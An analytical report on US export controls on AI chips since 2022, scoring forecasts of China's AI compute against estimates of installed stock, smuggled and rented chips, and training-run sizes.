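# How forecasts of Chinese AI compute after the 2022 export controls have fared

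## What was restricted, and how is Chinese AI compute counted?

Since October 2022 the United States has blocked most sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with much of the machinery for making them. US officials cited military reasons for limiting China's AI compute, the capacity of specialised chips to perform the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Some officials and analysts immediately forecast that China would fall far behind in compute, while others expected the controls to be evaded, fail or backfire. As of December 2026 there are enough estimates of what happened to check those forecasts, but checking them is difficult because the rules changed almost every year, forecasters often meant different things by "compute", and nearly every figure for the outcome is an estimate.

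### Chips, and why training takes so many of them

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. One such calculation, a multiplication or an addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The finished chip is a package with several parts. A die is one piece of processed silicon, and the logic dies do the arithmetic. Beside them sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic dies over thousands of very short wires. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a bigger chip put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two compute dies, which means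 that a count of Huawei's dies is twice the count of its chips. (People do mix these up.)

Training a large AI model requires many chips working together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a figure that appears in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). One H800 would have needed about 318 years, while two thousand would need about 58 days if they rarely waited for one another. Epoch AI says the most advanced models require tens of thousands of chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic. A good training chip therefore needs both raw speed and a fast connection to its neighbours, and the first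 American rule tested for that combination.

### The controls, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met two conditions. The chip had to move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable, so 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800. *Chip Specifications*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about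 15,800. BIS announced a presumption of denial for most applications to sell such chips to China.

The same package restricted chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* lists the thresholds: tools for making logic chips at the 16-nanometre generation or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. Smaller nanometre figures mean denser circuits. BIS also restricted the components Chinese toolmakers would need to build their own machines, and it barred chip factories anywhere in the world that depend on US technology from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. The Netherlands and Japan took time to add narrower equipment limits. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up on Dutch and Japanese machines.

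The chip rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could slow the connection, leave the computing speed unchanged and keep selling. CSIS learned from industry sources that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing some of the fuses built into its A100 chips for switching off defective parts. A product guide from Lenovo Press gives the A800's connection speed as 400 gigabytes per second, which is below the limit. The H800, a version of the H100, required minor re-engineering. US officials had assumed that a new design for China would take years, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, for about a year, those buyers could legally buy chips close to the best in the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by a newsletter on Chinese technology to count every source of supply, estimates that they bought about 121,000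 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem internally by December 2022. BIS (2023) corrected it in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if its total processing performance (the old speed-times-bits number) reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip's performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The density test was meant to catch efficient smaller chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. A band of chips below these thresholds faced lighter licensing. The new rule stopped A800 and H800 sales, covered 43 more countries, and required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries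 abroad. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on controlled chips that someone else owned in another country, which matters a great deal for counting Chinese compute.

Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just under a limit. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, or roughly 2,370 on the regulatory scale, and one of the thresholds for lighter licensing began at 2,400. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published the details within weeks of the rule in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s.

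BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (December 2024) announced controls on HBM, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the list of restricted buyers. Leading AI chips need HBM, so a Chinese designer with plenty of logic dies may still be unable to finish its chips. The trade journal WorldECR (2024) gives the HBM threshold as a density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the control also covered some foreign-made memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) recounts that the United States extended its controls to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. A further rule, of November 2026, is relevant to the projections to 2030.

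### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

"China's compute" can mean at least four things.

Yearly output is the compute that a chip designer, or all of a country's designers together, produces in one year. It excludes imported chips and is the natural measure of whether Huawei is replacing Nvidia.

Installed stock is all the chips a country or firm holds at a given date, including those bought legally before a ban and those smuggled in after it. Many of the estimates rely on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which counts chips once buyers have received them, even if they have not been switched on, and does not subtract chips that have worn out.

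Compute used includes chips that a country's companies rent abroad and excludes chips they rent to others. It can differ widely from compute owned. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they run on. ChinaTalk attributes more than a third of its total for China to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Two analysts who agree about every chip could therefore differ by that much if one counts compute owned and the other counts compute used.

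The largest training run is the biggest single computation that has produced a model. Its size is measured in total FLOP, while the other three quantities are capacities. If 50,000 chips each sustain 500 trillion operations per second for 100 days, the run totals about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The size of a run depends on how many chips one developer can gather and how long it is willing to commit them, and the country's total compute sets only an upper limit.

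Here is an invented example with two countries, A and B, in which all chips are identical. B cannot buy A's chips, but its companies can rent 300,000 chips in third countries in the first year and 950,000 in the second.

| Quantity | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 2 | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output (chips) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% → 2.5% |
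| Installed stock (chips) | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 | 450,000 | 20% → 11% |
| Compute used (chips) | 2,000,000 | 700,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 35% → 35% |
| Largest run (chips, for 100 days) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% → 100% |

Someone who predicted in year 1 that B would "fall further behind in compute" was right about output and stock, but wrong about use, where B held its place, and about the largest run, where B was never behind. These results are consistent because B concentrates its chips on one big project and rents what it can't buy. That leaves it far less compute for everything else, such as experiments and serving customers.

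### The H100-equivalent

Real chips are not identical, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e). The method of Epoch AI is to take a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide it by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips. (For chips that have no 8-bit mode, it compares 16-bit speeds.) Take Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which Epoch AI gives a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 does 1,979 trillion:

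1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.505

In H100 equivalents (H100e), 100,000 Ascend 950DTs count as about 50,500, and 100,000 H20s, at 0.15 each, count as 15,000. Some recent work uses Nvidia's newer and faster B300 as the unit instead. This makes every total smaller but does not change the ratios between them if the method of comparison stays the same.

H100e measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. Running a finished model for users (inference) often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data. The H20 has slow arithmetic but very fast memory, and Patel and colleagues found that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk also judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. If the 20 percent figure is right for the H20, a chip counted as 0.15 of an H100 is as fast as 1.2 H100s at inference, and H100e understates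 its inference performance eightfold. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that includes memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports comparable growth of only 2.6× in 8-bit compute.

H100e also ignores networking. It counts an H800 as exactly one H100, although Nvidia could sell the H800 to China only because its connection is slower. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results, which CSIS interprets as the penalty for training large models on H800s. H100e leaves out software as well. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to perform below their specifications in practice because Huawei's programming tools are much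 less mature than Nvidia's. H100e probably understates the inference capacity of a Chinese stock made up mostly of H20s and overstates the capacity of one made up mostly of Ascends.

The number of chips is also uncertain. Careful estimators report a 90% interval, the range they give a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by assigning a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, drawing from those ranges many times, and keeping the results between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The top of the interval is typically about twice the bottom for sales of known chips, but more than five times the bottom for chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that the inputs involve some guesswork, so the intervals can be too narrow. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 by 30 percent because of news about one smuggling plot.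 ChinaTalk also takes its Nvidia and Huawei counts largely from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two on those chips adds little evidence that either is right.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst wrote in 2023 that China's installed stock of AI compute would fall to a tenth of America's by the end of 2025. That forecast has a direction (down), a size (a tenth) and a date, and each needs its own score because a forecaster can easily get one right and another wrong. If the share falls to a tenth only in 2027, the analyst got the trend right but its speed wrong. If it falls to a third and stays there, the direction was right but the size was far off. A forecast that China would end up "far behind", with no number or date, can be scored only on direction.

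A forecast's score can't be more certain than the estimate of the outcome. Suppose the best estimate for the end of 2025 is 15 percent, with a 90% interval from 9 to 25 percent. The forecast of 10 percent would then fit the evidence, as would a forecast of 20 percent, but the evidence wouldn't show that either was correct. Only a forecast well outside the interval would be a clear miss, and even then the interval might be wrong.

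Conditional forecasts are the hardest to score. Many said "if China loses access to advanced chips, it will fall behind", but for the first year China kept its access through the A800 and H800. Those forecasts can't be scored for that year because their condition wasn't met. But an analyst who wrote that *the controls* would make China fall behind was also predicting that the controls would work despite any loopholes, so the A800 counts as evidence against that forecast. Deciding which of the two a forecaster meant has to rest on what they wrote at the time, because otherwise almost any failed prediction could be excused by adding a condition later.

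## What was predicted after the 2022 and 2023 controls?

Between October 2022 and March 2024, several analysts wrote that the controls would leave China behind in AI chips, AI models or both. Few gave a date, and none estimated the FLOP in China's largest training run or the compute the country would own. Some also mixed their forecasts with descriptions of the US government's aims. Anyone scoring these texts has to separate the two first, because a policy can miss its aim without making anyone's forecast wrong.

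### Allen's four chokepoints

In October 2022 Gregory Allen, who ran the AI governance project at CSIS, said the new rules targeted four "chokepoints" where Chinese companies depended on American technology: AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines. Each restriction closed a way around another, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips would also struggle to design their own or make them in China.

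Allen wrote that Washington had designed its actions to put roughly 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing firms out of business. In his account, it was also trying to shut down the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, and the best factories of the memory maker YMTC. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. These are Allen's harshest sentences, but they describe what Washington intended, and he did not write that the firms would close.

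His own predictions were milder. Without American spare parts and support staff, he wrote, the existing advanced factories "may be forced to slow or halt production". The word "may" makes that prediction almost impossible to get wrong. He was firmer that other Chinese companies and factories were unlikely to join SMIC and YMTC "anytime soon", even if those two kept going. He also expected the performance gap in AI chips to grow, because the administration intended to hold its thresholds constant while chips elsewhere improved.

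Allen cautioned that Chinese companies had seen the equipment controls coming and had bought far more machines than expected demand justified, and that the full consequences of this hoarding were not yet clear. He also described how China might get around the controls, by designing chips domestically with pirated copies of older design software and manufacturing them at home with older technology. Huawei had already announced a similar plan for its chip design arm, HiSilicon. Allen called this route complicated, expensive and risky, and wrote that the administration had taken steps to block it, but he did not estimate how likely it was to work.

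A month later, Allen (2022) was much bolder. In *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, he called the loss of American equipment, updates, parts and advice "the equivalent of a technological death sentence" for China's most advanced chip factories. The immediate consequences, he wrote, were "essentially guaranteed to be disastrous for China". That wording is close to a stated probability, and this is the easiest of his forecasts to get wrong. In the long term, he wrote, the policy could end in disaster for the United States instead if US allies developed substitutes for American technology and sold them to China.

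By 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had announced their own controls. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Allen judged that Chinese chip designers had been perhaps a year behind Nvidia before the controls, and that Chinese toolmakers were more than fifteen years behind the American state of the art. He wrote that China "could spend a trillion dollars and still fail", a claim that no outcome would contradict, because "could" also allows for success.

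### Chip factories and language models

Some critics thought Washington had acted too soon. They argued that a chip ban would hurt China more if it came later, because the compute needed for the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months. Rasser and Wolf (2022) disagreed in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. They argued that nobody can time such a move well when the other country hides its progress. They also thought waiting might reduce US leverage, since researchers might find methods that needed less compute and Chinese developers could legally rent computing abroad. This is a decent argument for acting early, but more efficient methods and foreign rentals are also reasons to expect the effect of the controls to fade.

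Rasser and Wolf's own forecast was about factories. They described the rule's main manufacturing goal as freezing Chinese logic chips at roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation, and they thought the ban on Americans servicing advanced Chinese factories was likely to contribute heavily to "an eventual degradation" of China's abilities. Degradation is a stronger claim than a freeze, since it means SMIC would end up less capable than it was in 2022. The forecast also depended on allies, as they warned that without Dutch and Japanese controls, Chinese factories could get equivalent tools as early as 2023.

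Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023), in *Running on Ice*, a study of Chinese chipmakers for the research firm Rhodium Group, examined the part of the industry that the controls largely left alone. At 20 to 45 nanometres, China's current and planned factories could process 1.97 million wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month, against 4.43 million in the rest of the world, which gives China about 31 percent of the total. This capacity has little bearing on AI compute because those generations are too coarse for a leading AI chip, but it is relevant to Allen's side prediction that China might now seek market power in older chips.

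In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued against the fear that regulating American AI companies would hand China the lead. They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones as of June 2023. From this they drew a weaker forecast, that China did not "appear poised to surge ahead", although it might "yet turn a corner".

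Toner, Xiao and Ding based their forecast only partly on chips. They had found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and three trained on Chinese ones, which showed how exposed the developers were to the controls. But they gave at least as much weight to censorship, burdensome regulation, a weak economy and reliance on research published abroad. If Chinese models caught up, that would count against their forecast, but it would not show whether the chip controls had failed.

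### The fixed-threshold argument

Most of the forecasts about chips rest on the same reasoning. US rules cap the performance of chips sold to China at a fixed level, while chips sold elsewhere keep improving, so a small gap grows into a large one even if the US never tightens the rules again.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the rate that makes this calculable: performance per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. If the best chip that China can legally buy never changes, and neither does its price, the disadvantage after *t* years is

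2^(*t*/2)

This gives a factor of 2 after two years, 4 after four and 16 after eight. If the count starts in October 2022, a Chinese buyer would get a quarter as much new compute as an American buyer for the same money in October 2026, and a sixteenth as much in October 2030.

Installed stock diverges more slowly than the performance of the best chips, because it includes everything bought in earlier years. Suppose two countries start with no chips and spend the same amount at the start of each year. One always buys the latest chips, and its purchases over four years are 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83 units of compute, or 7.24 in all. The other keeps buying the original chip and ends up with 4 units. Their stocks differ by a factor of 1.8, although by the end of the fourth year the best chips differ by a factor of 4. After eight years, the stocks differ by a factor of 4.5 and the best chips by a factor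 of 16. Differences in spending can easily matter more. If the first country also spends five times as much, its stock after four years is about 9 times as large. So a big American lead in compute isn't, by itself, evidence that the threshold caused it.

In early 2023, Nvidia was telling investors and customers that its modified chip for China was nearly as good as the original. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, replied in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* that "That's not going to cut it five years from now". He predicted that by about 2028 no chip that fitted under the 2022 limits would be globally competitive, and Chinese companies would look for compute outside China.

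In June 2023, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute and AI policy, pointed out a flaw in applying this reasoning to the 2022 rule. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he accepted the general argument and added that leading developers were using more chips as well as better ones. A developer stuck with old chips would have to match that growth in number, then multiply again to make up for the chips' age, and at some point would need 16 times as many. But when the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the compute behind China's largest model would fall progressively behind America's, Heim said he didn't think so under the rules at the time.

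His reason was the 2022 rule's connection test, which let Nvidia keep raising a chip's arithmetic speed indefinitely as long as the chip's connection stayed below a fixed threshold. Heim thought the slower connection made training only 10 percent, or perhaps 30 percent, more expensive, and suggested that an effective rule might need to raise the cost tenfold.

Later assessments support him. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes the A800 and H800 to "specification errors" in the 2022 controls. Allen later told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China had exceeded $9 billion in the year when those chips were legal, though he had no precise figure for the two chips alone. It is therefore fairer to start the compounding in October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection test, which moves the fourfold disadvantage to October 2027 and the sixteenfold one to October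 2031.

### Scharre's projection

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (CNAS, 2024) came closest to a numerical prediction for Chinese training. It estimates what a hypothetical developer limited to chips no better than those of 2020, the year of Nvidia's A100, would pay to match the largest American training runs. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the developer's cost is multiplied by 2^((year − 2020)/2.1), which is nearly 4 in 2024, about 5 in 2025 and about 10 in 2027. A $280 million training run in 2024 would cost the restricted developer about $1 billion, and a $10 billion run in 2028 would cost it $120 billion.

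The result is sensitive to the doubling time. Scharre's 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time was 1.6 to 2.91 years, and the same formula gives a 2027 penalty of about 5 to 21 across that range.

Scharre was careful about what he was claiming. The tenfold penalty assumed "maximally effective" controls, with no smuggling, no foreign rentals and no progress by Chinese chipmakers, and in that respect it was an upper bound. In another respect it was too kind, because it treated a shortage of good chips as something money could fix and ignored the difficulty of making huge numbers of old chips work together. He judged the immediate effect of the real controls "likely marginal". Part of the reason was that Chinese firms had already bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s. (ChinaTalk's later estimate is more than twice that.)

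Scharre predicted a delay in capability, a much less dramatic forecast than the one he made for cost. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, and he assumed that the compute required halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, offsetting a tenfold penalty takes 3.3 halvings, or about 28 months. This is consistent with his conclusion that restricted developers would be "only two to three years behind the frontier", provided that the better methods stayed widely available. On these assumptions, the delay grows by about four months for each further year without new chips.

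His assumptions imply FLOP figures for China, though he gave none. He projected the largest run in the world at 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and 8 × 10^27 in 2027. Dividing these figures by the penalty gives the compute that the same money would buy on 2020-era chips, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and 8 × 10^26 in 2027. A larger Chinese run would mean that the developer had better chips than the scenario allowed or had outspent the Americans, but a smaller one would be hard to interpret because the developer might have spent less.

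### Turning the claims into tests

Most of the forecasters did not say what outcome would prove them wrong, so the tests below add a date or a measure. Capability lag is how many months earlier the leading US model reached the best current Chinese model's score.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Horizon and condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen for CSIS, October 2022 | Other Chinese factories are unlikely to join SMIC and YMTC in advanced production | "Anytime soon"; no US parts or support | Several new Chinese factories making advanced chips by the end of 2025 |
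| Allen for CSIS, October 2022 | The gap in AI chip performance grows | No date; thresholds stay constant | The best chip on legal sale in China keeps pace with the best chip elsewhere |
| Allen, November 2022 | Immediate consequences are disastrous for China | Near and medium term; no condition | Chinese AI compute and advanced chip output both grow strongly in 2023 and 2024 |
| Rasser and Wolf, December 2022 | Chinese chipmaking eventually degrades | No date; allies join | SMIC makes finer chips than in 2022, and more of them |
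| Schneider, early 2023 | Modified US chips no longer suffice, and Chinese firms seek compute abroad | About 2028; the 2022 limits remain | Chinese firms rent little compute abroad in 2028 |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | No imminent Chinese surge in language models | No date or condition | A capability lag under 12 months by mid-2025 |
| Heim on 80,000 Hours, June 2023 | China's largest training runs do not fall progressively behind | While the 2022 rule lasts | The ratio between the largest US and Chinese runs widens steadily under that rule |
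| CNAS on smuggling, October 2023 | Chinese AI chips lag US and allied chips | "For years to come"; no condition | A Chinese chip matches Nvidia's best by the end of 2026 |
| Scharre for CNAS, March 2024 | A tenfold cost penalty, with capability two to three years behind | 2027; maximally effective controls | A lag far below two years although the controls were airtight |

The condition for Scharre's forecast was not met, because China kept buying H20s and renting controlled chips abroad. A short lag in 2027 would therefore not refute his model. The condition for Schneider's forecast was not met either, because BIS rewrote the 2022 limits, but his expectation that Chinese firms would look abroad for compute can still be checked.

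### The premises behind the compounding gap

The argument holds only if the threshold stays where it is. Allen and Scharre both reported that officials intended to keep it there. But Heim predicted that a fixed limit on arithmetic speed alone would cover an ordinary MacBook within about five years, and that American companies would object. BIS partly avoided this problem in 2023 by aiming its main test at data-centre chips. The US government has nonetheless both tightened and loosened the limit since then, as its treatment of the H20 showed.

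Enforcement was a worry from the start. In his October 2022 paper, Allen recalled that the Obama administration had blocked sales of Intel's Xeon processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, but the university kept building leading supercomputers with them by buying through shell companies. He warned that Chinese cloud companies could order 10 percent more chips than they needed for their data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home. He also thought BIS had far too little money for enforcement. A Chinese developer could also rent the newest chips in a third country, which was simpler because it broke no rule, and which avoided the compounding altogether. The historian Chris Miller, in the conversation with Schneider, noted that Alibaba's data centres outside China could at that time legally buy the controlled chips.

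The controls also depended on China lacking a good domestic substitute. Rasser and Wolf doubted that China could develop one with money alone, given its shortages of components, skilled people and know-how. By March 2024 SMIC had made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which was evidence against their view. Writing that month, Scharre expected SMIC to struggle to make such chips in large quantities, and still thought the controls could hinder China's access to large-scale compute for at least several years.

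The rate at which Chinese chips improve matters as much as how good they are. If they start with a quarter of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips and both double every two years, Nvidia's lead stays at four times. If Chinese chips double every three years instead, the lead doubles every six years, compared with every two years if they didn't improve at all.

Forecasters disagreed most about the last step, from compute to capability. Heim warned that controlling compute would stop working if someone found a method so efficient that anyone could train a leading model on a smartphone. Scharre's model assumed that methods would steadily improve, which is why he estimated that a tenfold penalty would cause a delay of two to three years. With chips doubling in performance per dollar every two years, a Chinese laboratory that halved the compute needed for a given result would make up for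 two years without new chips. It would gain on its American rivals only if they failed to adopt the same method.

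## How much AI compute does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 10 percent including smuggled chips. They could use perhaps 15 percent, because they also rent chips abroad. Forecasters who expected China to end up far behind were therefore right about the size of the gap. It is much harder to say how far China's share has fallen since 2022. The most quoted figures probably exaggerate the fall, and nobody has shown that the share Chinese companies *use* has fallen at all.

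### Four ways to count

One method, used by Epoch AI, is to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from company revenues, and then work out who bought them. Its total for China includes the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland companies bought through official channels, plus every Huawei Ascend. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and everything made by Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. The 5 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also reports that China's share has decreased over time. China had roughly 1.1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million, while Google alone owned about 5 million.

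A second method estimates which countries the chips end up in. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. This method counts chips by location, not ownership, so a chip that an American company installs in Ireland counts as Irish.

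ChinaTalk tried to count every source of supply, including those Epoch AI's ownership figure omits. In its supply-side article, it estimates 460,000 H100e of foreign chips bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, though the companion article gives the total as 2.7 million. That is about 14% of the world's compute, but it isn't comparable with the other two percentages because it is a share of compute used.

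The companion article, also from 2026, works backwards from demand. ChinaTalk estimates that running AI models for Chinese users and businesses keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. It assumes that 55 percent of the chips serving users are busy at any moment, which implies 431,000 H100e in service, and it adds 128,000 for training. Then it assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are doing anything at a given moment, and divides by that:

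(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

If the true percentage is 30, the answer is 1.9 million, and if it is 10, the answer is 5.6 million.

The agreement between the two ChinaTalk analysts is weaker evidence than it looks, although they didn't compare notes until they had finished and took it as a sign that they might be on the right track. The 431,000 already includes idle chips, because it comes from dividing by 55 percent, and the training figure already allows for clusters standing idle eight months a year. Dividing by 20 percent therefore counts some of this idleness twice. Dividing just the chips that are actually running, 237,000 plus a year-round average of about 34,000 for training, by the same 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. The 20 percent is also a guess, drawn from conversations and commonly proposed figures. It is a little hard to reconcile with the news that the Chinese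 developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 to save compute for existing ones, although one company can run short while another's chips sit in boxes.

### The fall from 37 to 14 percent

An often-quoted series based on Epoch AI's data on clusters (large groups of AI chips on one campus) puts China's share of world AI compute at about 37 percent in 2022 and about 14 percent in 2025. These data cover only a small part of the world's compute, so the drop is weaker support for the forecasts than it appears.

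Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled the dataset from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. The United States had about 75 percent of the performance they found and China had 15 percent, but they estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. They believed the split between countries was still broadly representative, which is true only if Chinese and American owners are about equally open about their systems every year. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

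The dataset's entry rule may also distort the trend in China's measured share. A cluster qualifies only if it has at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster when it opens. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips. A Chinese cluster that would have qualified easily in 2022 could be too small to count in 2025, and China's measured share would then fall even if it kept building at the same pace. The rule also excludes small American clusters, but it lowers the measured share of whichever country spreads its chips more thinly.

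Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s, the leading chip of the time, before the first controls. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 figure of 37 percent of the world's compute. The A100 estimate leaves out China's older chips and government supercomputers, but it also leaves out Google's in-house chips, which added to the rest of the world's total. If China's share really was 10 to 20 percent in 2022, it has fallen much less than the quoted series implies.

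People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the numbers. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), for instance, gives 15 percent as China's share of "global AI compute". This is close to ChinaTalk's 14 percent only by coincidence, because the cluster data sort chips by location, while ChinaTalk's total includes more than a million H100e in other countries.

### Adding the missing chips

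The estimates for the end of 2025 mostly fit together once the missing categories go back in.

| Step | Adds (H100e) | Running total (H100e) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia and AMD purchases, plus Huawei chips | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 6–7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 2.0 million | about 10% |
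| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 3.0 million | about 15% |

The second step uses ChinaTalk's counts for Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller designers. The third uses Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates smuggling from court cases and from reporting on China's grey market. Only the 0.2 million from the smaller Chinese designers adds to the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled and rented chips.

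The customs estimate is best compared with the third row, since both cover chips physically in China. Both come to about 10 percent, though some of that agreement may be luck, because it isn't clear how many smuggled servers appear in customs records. Chinese buyers have less reason to hide them than the sellers do, since selling controlled chips is legal within China. The share would be about 8 percent with smuggling at the bottom of its interval and about 14 percent at the top, which is still far below the United States.

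Rented compute is the least certain item. ChinaTalk estimates it at 1.03 million H100e by adding up known projects, above all a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and allowing for unreported ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million. The low figure rests on reported rentals. For the high figure, King started with all 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the compute that American AI laboratories use, leaving everything Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the truth is probably near the low end. At the high end, Chinese companies would be using more than half the world's AI compute, which is implausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes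 a single $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in moving data over long distances, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

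China's own published totals are roughly similar. Tao cites an official count of 788 exaFLOP per second (788 × 10^18 operations) at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this equals roughly 800,000 H100e. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that gives 1,590 exaFLOP per second for the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100e if the precision is the same. That is fairly close to the 2.0 million in the table. But this second figure may well use a broader definition, because the official total would have had to double in six months, and the research firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaFLOP per second for the same date.

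### Horinger and the gigawatt site

The gap is wider still at individual sites, which matter for large training runs. The Chinese site with the best public evidence is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI uses satellite images and counts a building as operational when it looks finished and its cooling tower fans appear to be turning, though for one building it also considered the cars parked outside.

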